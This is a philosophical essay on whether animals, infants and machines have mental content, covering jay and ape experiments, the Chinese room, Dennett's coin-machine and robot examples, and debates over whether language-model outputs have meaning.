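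Mann and Pain worry that the remaining dispute is verbal. Both sides agree about the frog's eyes, tongue and ancestors, and disagree only about whether to call its signal "false" when it snaps at a shadow. Mann and Pain may be right about frogs, but the two sides also disagree about where human beliefs come from. Millikan thinks beliefs are a more complex product of the same kinds of process that gave the frog's signal its content, while Hutto and Myin think content appeared only when people began to take part in certain social practices.

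### How could creatures without content create it?

This social account seems to go round in a circle. *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* sets out the problem in four steps:

1. Content develops through cooperation and social practices.
2. Taking part in these practices requires intelligence.
3. Intelligence requires intentionality.
4. Intentionality requires content.

If all four are true, people needed content before they could take part in the practices that were supposed to give it to them. *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin's second book, avoids this circularity by rejecting the fourth. If Ur-intentionality is real, creatures could have been intelligent enough to take part in social practices without having content.

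Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, turn this into a programme of research. They propose that philosophers try to explain how content arose instead of looking for something in nature that it is identical with. Their story begins with animals that evolution and learning have directed at particular things. Some of these animals come to cooperate and to conform to what others do. This conformity leads to shared practices, including language, in which people make claims and attribute beliefs to one another. On their account, nothing could be true or false before these practices existed.

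An invented example shows how much the middle of Hutto and Satne's story has to explain. Imagine a band of early humans who shout "mok" when they see a wolf. A child shouts it at a fox, and the adults scowl at her until she stops. Nobody has to *think* she has made a mistake, because scowling at odd behaviour could be a habit that needs no content. The story works so far, but the child now only does what the others do. Suppose the whole band then shouts "mok" at a fox. Everyone conforms, so conformity gives us no reason to say they are wrong, although we would naturally say they are.

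One explanation of their mistake is that shouting "mok" survived as a custom because it helped people when there really was a wolf. This is Millikan's explanation, with cultural selection in place of natural selection. But if a history of selection can make a person's shout false, it is hard to see why it can't do the same for a vervet monkey's alarm call. Content would then have existed long before human practices.

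Hutto and Satne could say instead that the shout becomes a claim when people begin to question it, deny it and ask one another for reasons, as Brandom and Haugeland suggest, which would keep content within human practices. But someone who asks for a reason seems already to think that the speaker may be wrong, and that thought has content. A defender could reply that the change was gradual, and that there need not have been a first claim any more than there was a first speaker of French. That is reasonable, but a gradual change still needs explaining. Nobody has yet described the small steps from scowling at a child to telling her that she is wrong, as historians can for the change from Latin to French.

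## What do experiments on animals and infants show about a human-only view?

If nothing was true or false before people had shared practices, then a bird that digs for food in the wrong place has failed to find it but was never wrong about where the food was. The same goes for a baby who can't yet talk. Experiments can't detect content directly, but researchers can design them so that an animal that represents some fact should behave differently from one that follows a cue or a habit.

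### Jays that dig for worms or peanuts

Scrub jays hide food and dig it up later. They prefer wax worms, which are moth larvae, to peanuts, but worms rot and peanuts keep. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether jays remember how long ago they hid each kind of food:

1. A jay hid one food in one half of a tray of sand while a cover blocked the other half.
2. Five days (120 hours) later, it hid the other food in the other half.
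3. Four hours after that, it could search both halves.

When the jay came back, the worms were therefore either 4 or 124 hours old. One group of birds had found in training that worms were rotten after 124 hours. For a second group, the researchers always replaced the old worms with fresh ones. For a third, they took the old worms away, as a thief would. Before the tests, they removed all the food and changed the sand so that the birds could not rely on sight or smell.

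| What the birds had learned about old worms | Searched the worm side first at 4 hours | Searched the worm side first at 124 hours |
|---|---|---|
| They rot | 80% | 0% |
| They stay fresh | 100% | 100% |
| They disappear | 100% | 71% |

Only five birds in the first group completed the tests, so 80 per cent of them is four birds.

This is roughly what we would expect if the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. It is harder to explain by association. Each trial used a new tray with its own surround of Lego bricks, so the jays had never been rewarded for searching either half. If the first group had simply preferred worms, they would have gone to the worm side both times. And if jays just forget worms sooner than peanuts, the second group should have switched to the peanuts as well.

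However, the first group's behaviour also fits a simpler rule, which is to search wherever food was hidden most recently. That was the worm side at 4 hours and the peanut side at 124 hours. The second group didn't follow this rule, but the first group could have learned it because it worked in their training. According to the review *Time in mind*, Clayton and Dickinson's later experiments established that the jays did not rely on how familiar each part of the tray was. *Why might animals remember?* reports that jays can learn to look for worms after a long interval and not after a short one, which is the opposite of what a fading memory would produce. It also reports that they change their expectations about one store of food after discovering that other food of the same kind has decayed at an unexpected rate.

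Attempts to repeat the original result have been less impressive. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) used four trays, including two in which the birds could not hide anything, so that avoiding the worms would not automatically mean choosing the nuts. Only four of the 11 jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went to the worm tray first. After 76 hours, when the worms should have been rotten, one went to the pine nuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays, as we would expect if they were choosing at random. Over the whole 20 minutes, the birds searched the nut tray most after the long delay, but the difference between the delays was not statistically significant. Worsfold and colleagues say their data provide additional confidence in the earlier findings, but data from four birds can't add much. The earlier series of controls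 provides better support, as does the evidence that *Episodic memory in animals?* also reports for two other food-hiding species, magpies and black-capped chickadees.

Some clever animals fail tests of this kind. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* reports that the animals found the rewards by using associations with locations. So the method can distinguish between the two explanations, at least sometimes.

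Clayton and Dickinson called the memory they found in jays "episodic-like" because a jay's digging can't show whether it relives hiding the worm. Whether it does is a question about consciousness. A theory of content requires only a state that can be accurate or inaccurate, and a jay's memory could be either even if the jay had no conscious experience of remembering.

### Apes that watch a man make a mistake

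The jay experiments concern memories of food, but other researchers have asked whether animals can track what someone else believes. This matters because Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the concept of belief.

For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed short films to 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and recorded where they looked. In the films, a man chases an ape-like character, King Kong, who hides in one of two haystacks and then moves to the other. In one version the man sees the move, and in the other he has already left. While the man is away, King Kong runs off. The man then returns and walks towards the middle, giving no sign of which haystack he will search.

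The apes have seen that both haystacks are empty. If they expect the man to act on his false belief, they should look at the second haystack in the first version and at the first haystack in the other. No rule such as "look where King Kong was last" gives the right answer in both versions. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man would expect King Kong to be. This could easily have been chance (p = 0.098). In a second experiment, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box (p = 0.016). The combined result of the two experiments was also significant.

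The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that general effects of attention and memory, rather than an understanding of minds, guided where the apes looked. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, using an inanimate version of the films. The apes attended to the main events but showed no significant tendency to look at the correct place. This is only moderate evidence against Heyes's suggestion, because the apes also made far fewer anticipatory looks, which made any such tendency harder to detect.

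Krupenye and colleagues admit that an ape could also, in principle, pass any test of this type without any idea of belief, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with a barrier that looked opaque. Some apes had learned from their own experience that they could see through it, and others that they couldn't. All of them then watched a man behind such a barrier while an object moved. The man's behaviour didn't show whether he could see through the barrier, so an ape could work this out only from its own experience. The researchers concluded that the apes did so.

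Looking is a subtle measure, but apes have also used this ability to help someone. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, an experimenter tried to open the box where he wrongly believed his object was. The apes tended to choose the other box, which held the object, as if they had realised what he wanted. When he simply didn't know where it was, they chose at random. But an ape could also do this by knowing that people return to where they left things, without thinking about beliefs.

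Even if that simpler explanation accounts for all these results, the ape still has to keep track of where the man last saw King Kong, and by then King Kong is no longer there. So the rule removes the need for the ape to think about beliefs, but the ape still needs its own memory of a past event, and that memory could be mistaken. Only an explanation like Heyes's, in which cues move the ape's eyes directly, would do without both. Critics of research on animal minds often argue about whether apes understand other minds. If apes don't, Davidson's view of belief would stand, but it wouldn't follow that apes' own states have no content.

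### Babies and the screen that falls too far

Experiments with infants can test whether content depends on language, but not whether it depends on being human. In 1987 the psychologist Renée Baillargeon showed babies of about four and a half months a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. She then placed a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the "impossible" event, the screen hid the box but then swung through the full 180 degrees, because a hidden mechanism had removed the box. The babies looked longer at the impossible event. Some babies a month younger did too, mainly those who had quickly lost interest in the moving screen.

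This method relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that contradict their expectations. If the babies represented the hidden box as still being there, the full swing should have surprised them. If they responded only to what was new, they should have looked longer at the *possible* event, because they had already seen the full swing many times. With no box in the screen's path, babies did not look longer at the full swing.

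Critics have offered two explanations that don't require the babies to have represented the hidden box. One is that babies like to watch more movement, and some later experiments with the screen suggested that this preference was enough to explain the result. The other is that babies who aren't yet bored prefer what is familiar, which in this case was the full swing. Both explanations have to account for the difference the box made in the original study. The second can do so if the box gave the babies more to take in, so that they went back to watching something they knew. The dispute about this experiment is unresolved. Even if the babies did represent the box, looking longer doesn't show that they thought "I was wrong", which is what Davidson meant by surprise.

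The evidence that infants understand false beliefs has fared worse. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that most of 20 toddlers aged 25 months looked where a woman would search if she acted on a false belief. Their test was the model for the ape films. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues reported that they failed to repeat the finding with 48 two- and three-year-olds. They then preregistered a larger, more tightly controlled study, and failed again with 78 children of the original age.

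A failure of this sort may mean that toddlers don't follow other people's beliefs, or only that the films don't get them to look ahead. ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that run the same infant study in parallel, therefore began with the easier question of whether toddlers look differently when a person knows where something is than when the person doesn't. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that toddlers follow false beliefs, because I can know that you don't know where your keys are without thinking that you believe they are in the kitchen.

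Researchers have not yet settled whether children understand false beliefs before they pass the traditional tests at about age four. The ape results are also less secure, because they depend on a method that has proved unreliable with the children it was designed for. The jay experiments don't depend on that method.

### Three ways to resist

Defenders of the human-only view can accept every one of these results and dispute what follows from them.

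The researchers tested the rival explanations of the jay's behaviour, which were habit, preference, forgetting and familiarity. This counts against a comparison Davidson could make, that talk of a jay's memories is useful but false, like talk of what a missile wants. The experiments also weaken his complaint that we can't say what an animal believes. Colin Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, argues that if we compare what dogs and people can tell apart, we should be able to specify a dog's belief in human language, if long-windedly. The word "worm" assumes biology that no jay knows, but we could instead say "the tasty kind of food, in the left half of this tray, from five days ago, and so no good by now", which assumes much less and whose parts each correspond to something the researchers varied.

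The jay's choice of where to dig looks like a simple form of inference. The jay faces fresh sand with nothing in it, and it may dig on opposite sides of two trays that look alike. Where it digs depends on combining one thing it has learned (these go bad) with another (I put them there days ago), and each affects the choice only together with the other. Brandom would say that the jay only discriminates, like the parrot that squawks at red things, but the parrot is responding to something red in front of it. He can reply that nobody holds the jay responsible for inferring correctly, and that the jay can't ask another jay for its reasons. That is true, and if concepts require such a practice, jays have no concepts, but their memories could still be inaccurate.

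Hutto and Myin have more room to manoeuvre, since they already accept directedness without content. The *objection from animal minds* is that their account, and social theories of content in general, can't cover the range of what animals do. It goes roughly like this:

1. An animal that is merely directed at an object should respond to it in much the same way each time, unless something gets in the way. Frogs do this with flies.
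2. Many animals respond differently to the same kind of object depending on its properties. A woodpecker finch uses a twig to dig out larvae, but if the twig is too long it first breaks a piece off.
3. Perhaps the finch is directed at bundles of properties, such as a twig's being short and smooth. But a jay adjusts to properties that it can't perceive when it acts, such as whether a buried worm has rotted.
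4. The best explanation is that the jay represents the worm *as* fresh or *as* rotten, and a state that represents something as being a certain way has content.

The argument works well against the idea that everything an animal does is a fixed response to what is in front of it, but Hutto and Myin need not accept that idea. They say that animals can learn new responses, and that basic remembering and imagining may involve inner stand-ins for absent things. A stand-in may even correspond to the thing it replaces, and the animal may exploit this correspondence. They still don't think the stand-in has content unless conditions of truth or accuracy help explain what the animal does.

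Supporters of the objection answer that animals are sensitive to their own errors. For example, jays that found rotten worms changed where they searched. I don't think this is enough by itself. A rat will also stop pressing a lever when the food stops coming, and a weakening connection can explain that without anything in the rat registering that a memory was false.

A better answer starts from a possible error. If someone secretly swapped the two halves of the tray, the jay would dig in the wrong half. We would explain this failure by a mismatch between its stand-in and where the worms were, and its usual success by a match. On Shea's theory, a mismatch that explains failure in this way is a misrepresentation. Hutto and Myin can insist that a mismatch isn't a falsehood, because the stand-in isn't a claim. But they have then accepted an inner state that is about absent food and guides the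 bird well or badly depending on whether it fits the facts. They would be reserving the word "content" for something more like assertion, and most naturalists never claimed that jays assert things.

Nobody has yet explained the jay experiments in detail in Hutto and Myin's terms. Until somebody does, the explanation by content has the advantage, because researchers used it to predict which birds would switch sides.

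### Could any behaviour refute the human-only view?

What the experiments show depends on which claim the view makes. Someone might hold that only humans can remember when a particular thing happened, act on things that are absent, or predict what a mistaken person will do. Experiments can refute these claims because they are about abilities. Experiments on jays have made the first two hard to defend, but the third is still open.

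Other versions define content. If having content consists in taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, then a jay's skill at recovering hidden food could not show that it has content. Jays would have to exchange reasons with one another. A defender can fairly reply that this is not a flaw in the view, since no amount of devotion between two swans could show that they are married. Opponents are in a similar position, because it is hard to imagine a behaviour of *E. coli* that would force Millikan to deny that it has content.

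But a theory of what something is can still lose support. Allen compares the study of intentionality to early work on gold. People began with rough signs such as colour, hardness and density, compared many samples, and changed their idea of gold as they learned about atoms. If they had fixed a definition at the start, it would have determined which samples counted as gold before they had studied them. In the same way, we can start with human belief and ask which of its features occur together in other creatures, and which of them explain behaviour. If states that can fail to match the facts explain behaviour in jays in much the way they do in people, then a theory that draws a boundary between the two has to show what we would miss by ignoring it. Brandom has a good answer for science, law and argument, which jays don't take part in, but a weaker one for remembering where food is.

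The social theories also rest on premises that experiments can test. Clear evidence that apes or infants understand that they can be mistaken would refute Davidson's argument, however one defines content. The evidence so far isn't clear enough, but better experiments might produce evidence that is.

A defender of the human-only view can't reasonably raise the standard only for animals. Any behaviour, including speech, can be redescribed as a very complicated set of dispositions. If that were a reason to deny content to a jay that passes every control, it would also be a reason to deny content to humans.

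## Is the meaning of a machine's symbols borrowed from people?

When someone presses 7 + 5 = on a pocket calculator, it displays "12". A shopper may take this to mean twelve pounds and a carpenter twelve centimetres, but the calculator works the same way for both. A jay's memory of a buried worm, by contrast, at least guides the jay's own behaviour.

The circuits don't even determine whether the calculator is adding. One of its basic components has two inputs and one output, and the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If engineers let a high voltage stand for "true" and a low one for "false", the component computes "and". If they swap these meanings, the same component computes "or", because its output now stands for "false" only when both inputs do. Most philosophers therefore agree that the calculator's numerals have derived intentionality, which comes from the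 people who chose the marks and read them.

Philosophers disagree about what a calculator lacks, and so about whether other machines could have it. John Searle thought that no machine could get what is missing just by running a program. Dretske thought the calculator lacked a certain kind of learning. Dennett denied that anything fundamental is missing, because he thought human thoughts get their content in much the same way as a machine's symbols do.

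### The Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes other characters back. The rulebook is so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he has no idea whether a question was about a hamburger or the weather. His argument is roughly this:

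1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. In the room, Searle follows such rules and doesn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
4. So running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand Chinese.

Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain might think too.

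Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this only shows that *he* wouldn't understand. People are unaware of much of what their own visual systems do, so we can't assume that Searle would be aware of everything that happens in his head.

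Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, so that some of its symbols would depend on hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send more characters into the room, and he wouldn't know where they came from. That is true, but theories like Dretske's and Millikan's don't require any part of a system to know what the system's signals are about. The cells in a frog's eye, for example, don't know anything about flies. Dretske and Millikan could agree that the room as Searle first described it has no original content about hamburgers, since its characters lead only to other characters, but still think that the robot's history might make a difference.

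In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three statements about thirst. "I am very thirsty" reports a state with *intrinsic* intentionality, his term for original intentionality. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" has *derived* intentionality, because it means this only to people who use French. We say "My lawn is very thirsty" because the lawn behaves *as if* it wanted water, but the statement doesn't report any intentionality. The calculator's "12" has derived intentionality, and we say that the calculator "knows" its sums because it behaves as if it did.

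Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the same division to language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Keshet compares them with a thermometer that displays 22°C. If the reading is wrong, Keshet argues, the thermometer is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because the reading means nothing for the thermometer itself. However, a thermometer in direct sunlight may display 35°C when the air is at 22°C, even though its mechanism is working properly. The contrast between malfunctions and mistakes therefore doesn't separate thermometers from minds. To do that, we need to know what makes a reading mean something *for* the device. Allen similarly complains that Searle's argument relies on a notion of understanding that is "not entirely clear".

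### Does content require consciousness?

Searle's fullest answer was that intentionality depends on consciousness. Somebody can want water without wanting H2O, although water is H2O. He argued that which of these she wants depends on how the thing appears to her when she consciously wants it. Her behaviour and the state of her neurons can't settle the question, in his view, because both descriptions fit them equally well. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, but on Searle's account this counts as a belief only because it could become conscious.

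Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, have since defended theories of *phenomenal intentionality*, on which some states have content simply because of what it is like to be in them. If it looks to you as if there is a red ball on the table, your experience presents the world as being a certain way, whatever caused it and whatever your eyes evolved to do. Stronger versions add that all other content depends on content of this kind. Swampman poses little difficulty for these theories, because he can think about things from his first moment if he is conscious.

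These theories have more trouble with unconscious processing, such as the kind that lets us see coal as black in bright sunlight. Searle had to say that this processing is just neurology, without any content, but perceptual psychologists explain it by what its states represent. The theories also don't naturalise intentionality unless someone can also explain consciousness without presupposing content. Their supporters may not mind, since many of them think the naturalists' project was a mistake. But we can't use such a theory to decide which machines have thoughts of their own until we know which machines are conscious.

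None of this favours humans over other animals. In his 1980 paper, Searle said that we naturally attribute intentionality to apes, monkeys and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. A theory based on consciousness excludes calculators and any other machine that isn't conscious, but it includes every animal with the right sort of experience. It is therefore a restrictive account, but not a version of the human-only view.

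### What the symbols mean to the machine

In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), Dretske agreed with Searle about the computers of his day, arguing that a computer has no access to the meaning of its symbols. If the symbols get their meaning only from the purposes of the people who use them, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with them. This argument does not depend on consciousness.

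The calculator shows what he had in mind. Suppose someone covers the numerals on its keys and display with letters and uses it to encode messages. The symbols now mean something different, but the same currents flow through the same circuits. Meaning did make a difference for the rat that learned to press a lever when a lamp was on. The rat's internal state came to control its behaviour *because* it indicated that the lamp was on.

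On this view, a machine could have content if its states came to control what it does in the same way. Imagine a warehouse robot that at first moves about at random. One of its internal states occurs only when a charging point is near, so stopping to plug itself in brings a recharge only when the robot is in that state. If the robot's learning mechanism strengthens whatever leads to a recharge, the state will come to make it stop and plug itself in. Its designers didn't give the state this job and may not know the state exists. On Dretske's 1988 theory, the state has acquired the function of indicating a charging point. If the robot later stops at a shiny door handle and tries to plug itself in, it has made a mistake, whatever its designers intended.

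Evolution determined what would count as a reward for the rat, and Dretske didn't think that this deprived the rat of content. This suggests that the robot can have content too, even though people chose what would count as a reward for it. Dretske told Dennett in a letter that people could in principle create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created.

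Dennett thought that the word "access" conflated two ideas. A state can mean something to a creature, by mattering to its life, even if the creature can't tell what the state means. A newly hatched cuckoo chick, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which gets rid of its rivals for food, though the chick presumably has no idea why it does this. Dennett is right that a creature doesn't have to understand its own states, but this doesn't affect Dretske's main point, which was that the meaning of the calculator's symbols explained nothing the calculator did.

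### The coin detector in Panama

Dennett's more ambitious claim was that human content is no more original than a machine's. He started from the drinks machine that detects quarters in the United States and quarter-balboas in Panama. When he first raised the example, Fodor told him it was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality.

Dennett readily accepted that what the drinks machine's internal state means depends on what people have selected the machine to do. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine because it can recognise quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection. If the machine ends up in Panama by accident, its first acceptance there means nothing, and its state has no new meaning until somebody puts the machine to use. Sometimes two accounts of what a device is for fit equally well, and Dennett thinks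 there is then no further fact about what it really detects.

Dennett thinks that we should say the same about people. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet where the fields are full of schmorses, animals that look just like horses but belong to another species, and Jones looks at one. He might falsely believe that he is seeing a horse, truly believe that he is seeing a schmorse, or be so confused by the move that he believes neither. Dennett's opponents believe that there must be a fact about what Jones is thinking, whether or not anybody can discover it. Dennett sees no more reason to expect a hidden fact here than in the case of the coins.

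Dennett tells a story about a robot to persuade those who find this incredible. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you climb into a hibernation capsule and leave a robot you have built to carry you about and protect you until 2401. It must find energy, avoid dangers and make deals with other people's robots. Because you will be asleep, it must also set its own goals, some of which may turn out badly for you. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's apparent perceptions and plans are about things only because of your purpose in building it. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, our bodies are survival machines for our genes. Natural selection built them in roughly the way you built the robot. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours.

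The story does give us a good reason not to deny that the robot has content merely because somebody built it. If it has learned from its own mistakes for four hundred years, how it began hardly seems to matter.

The conclusion about people is less convincing, because Dennett uses "derived" in two ways. A calculator's numerals are about numbers because people already have thoughts about numbers. Natural selection, as Dennett himself says, involves no representation at all. Selection may well explain how our thoughts came to have content, but we can't have borrowed that content from selection, because selection has none. Millikan, who gives evolution as large a role as Dennett does, can therefore say that the bee's dance has original content.

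Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, also argues that something can be partly explained by something else without being derived from it. A shirt may be white partly because its owner didn't spill coffee on it this morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. Nanay's two main objections, however, concern biology. The first is that Dennett has to assume that selection can explain why organisms have the traits they do. The philosopher Elliott Sober, like Dretske, has denied this. On their view, an animal that inherits a useful trait from her mother doesn't owe it to the early death of an uncle who lacked it. Nanay has argued elsewhere that selection can sometimes explain why organisms have their traits, so he objects here only that Dennett relies on a very controversial claim.

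His second objection is that the parallel between design and selection breaks down. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because somebody designed that corkscrew, or that type of corkscrew, to open them. Your heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured *other* hearts, your ancestors', for pumping blood. Dennett therefore has to explain what makes your heart and theirs the same type of thing, and Nanay considers three answers:

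- They have the same function. This is circular, because function was what we wanted to explain.
- They look alike. But a fish's heart looks very different from a bird's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Copies of the same genes produced them. But by this test an eagle's wing is the same type of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

Counting only recent ancestors would not repair the last answer, because the eagle's eyes and the amphibian's eyes do seem to be of one type, yet they are as far apart in time as the wing and the foreleg. According to Nanay, the only relevant difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing but began to favour forelimbs for something new. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires an appeal to function, which makes the account circular again.

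If this objection worked, it would threaten every theory that bases functions on past selection, including Millikan's. But it seems to have an answer. We can trace a single line of descent from the amphibian's forelimbs to the eagle's and see that selection has favoured flight in the most recent part of that line, without first deciding whether wings and forelegs are the same type of thing. So the better reason for rejecting Dennett's parallel is the simpler one, that selection has no content for us to borrow.

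Nanay adds that rejecting it doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. To find that out, he says, we have to look in detail at how actual computers work.

### A bat in the window

Nobody mistakes a calculator for someone with opinions about numbers, but a chatbot can write whole paragraphs of English that no person has ever written. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, provide a good sentence to test:

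*A bat is stuck in the window.*

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a fluttering noise in his attic at dusk, and the chatbot replies that there is an animal at the window. We would naturally say that the reply is about an animal and that it is false if no animal is there.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an influential argument for doubting that language models can learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, and argued that a system can't learn this relation from the form of the words alone. In their best-known example, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the islanders. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick,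 so it can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller's argument has turned out to be a poor forecast of what language models can do. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. Many of them have also learned from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers, so the argument no longer fits them exactly. But Bender and Koller were asking whether a system could *learn* what words mean. Even a system that hasn't learned this might produce words that have a meaning.

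Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that people borrow meaning from one another all the time. Suppose Luke, a student, has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only real belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about either man.

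Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from other people, whose use of it goes back to Peano. His own experience and knowledge can't explain this, since he has never met Peano and couldn't pick him out. Similarly, many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech". Language models learn from text with the same kind of history, so perhaps their words refer as Luke's do. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community, and they leave open whether belonging requires an intention to use words as others do. They warn that, if it does, we shouldn't demand more of a model than of a small child, who can't describe any such intention.

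This account works well for "window". It is less clear how it applies to "bat", because English has two unrelated words with that spelling, one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Each has its own history, and both appeared in the chatbot's training data.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) go further and drop the requirement of intentions. Their first case involves no sentences. A bank's neural network, SmartCredit, gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, which is too low for a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her about 150,000 connections between artificial neurons, but this doesn't help. She gets closer to an answer when she hears that programmers trained the network to match human assessors' scores in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same network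 might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

According to Cappelen and Dever, theories about the history of words include conditions that apply only to humans, such as an intention to defer to earlier speakers. They want to drop these conditions when interpreting machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Cappelen and Dever propose that an artificial system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of a body of information it received in training.

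Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this gives strange results for names that many people share. Suppose most of the information about "Muhammad" in a system's training data came from a famous boxer. Then whenever the system told some other Muhammad his credit score, it would be talking about the boxer. The sentence about the bat raises a similar problem if animals and cricket equipment both supplied plenty of information. Cappelen and Dever could reply that we should look for the source of the word as it occurs in a given context, not of every word with that spelling. That seems sensible, but then we need a way to decide which past uses are relevant.

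Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that, on Millikan's theory of language, people keep copying words because doing so helps both speakers and hearers. "Bat" has survived partly because it gets hearers to think of bats, and statements have survived because they often give hearers true beliefs. A copy of a word can keep its function even if no thought lies behind it on a particular occasion, just as a damaged heart keeps the function of pumping.

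Grindrod adds that the function must help explain why the word appeared on this occasion. This excludes the ants and, he thinks, a very simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. He thinks a language model passes the test because its training has made it sensitive to the circumstances in which people use each word, and these depend on what the word is for.

The simple program may not fail, since it too puts "bat" after "a" because people have written "a bat" for their own purposes. The difference looks like one of degree. But Grindrod's approach gives a natural result for the chatbot's reply. The man has mentioned fluttering, an attic and dusk, which go with people's uses of "bat" to talk about the animal. Those uses explain why the chatbot produced "bat" here, so this copy inherits their function. The word means the animal even if nobody intended it to on this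 occasion.

Grindrod reaches the same conclusion in a second way, using Gareth Evans's account of names. People who met Aristotle kept his name attached to him by adding to what others knew about him. The rest of us have only picked up information and passed it on, yet we can still refer to him. Grindrod suggests that a language model relates to everything as we relate to Aristotle, because it depends on people who have dealt with the things themselves. It therefore borrows the meaning of its words from people, as we do with most of ours.

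### Do words need an intention behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all of these answers. Their argument has two premises:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have suitable intentions.

So what a language model produces has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat and assumes that she means that. Yet most of us would judge that she has said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helped to settle what she said, even against the most natural interpretation. They argue that the point applies to all words. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but footwear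 in Canada, so we need to know which kind of English the speaker means to use. The intention doesn't have to be explicit. It is enough that a thought about the animal leads Sita to say "bat".

They also think intentions explain how Luke borrows the word "Peano". They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. If I hear about Napoleon and name my aardvark "Napoleon" because I like the name, I haven't borrowed the reference.

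Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how language models work. A model receives numerical codes for short strings of characters rather than words, and many of these strings mean nothing on their own. It learns which codes tend to follow which, and chooses the next one partly at random. A model of the same design could learn from data on proteins or brain scans instead. If somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks about those places, remembers a train and recommends it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that nothing like this happens in a model, which has no memories of either place.

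One of their arguments is weak. They say that "bat" gets the same code whether it stands for an animal or for sports equipment, so the code can't distinguish the two. This is true only of the model's starting code. As Grindrod explains, the model then repeatedly adjusts the code for each word to fit the words around it, so "bat" after "fluttering" ends up with a different code from "bat" after "cricket". Whether such codes represent anything is a further question.

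The first premise is even more doubtful. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can settle what an ambiguous word means, but it leaves open whether something else could settle it when there is no intention. Grindrod also cites the philosopher Emma Borg, who argues that even if Grice is right that speakers' intentions gave rise to the conventions of language, it doesn't follow that everyone who uses a convention needs such an intention each time.

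An automatic system at a railway station joins up recorded words to announce that the next train at platform 2 is the 10.15 to Leeds. Nobody may have intended to say this, but if the train goes to York instead, the announcement was surely false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the engineers intended passengers to take the announcements as English, since they accept that a photocopy of a book keeps its author's meaning. But the companies that build chatbots also intend people to take the chatbots' output as English. If such a general intention is enough to give the station's announcement meaning, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for "A bat is stuck in the window".

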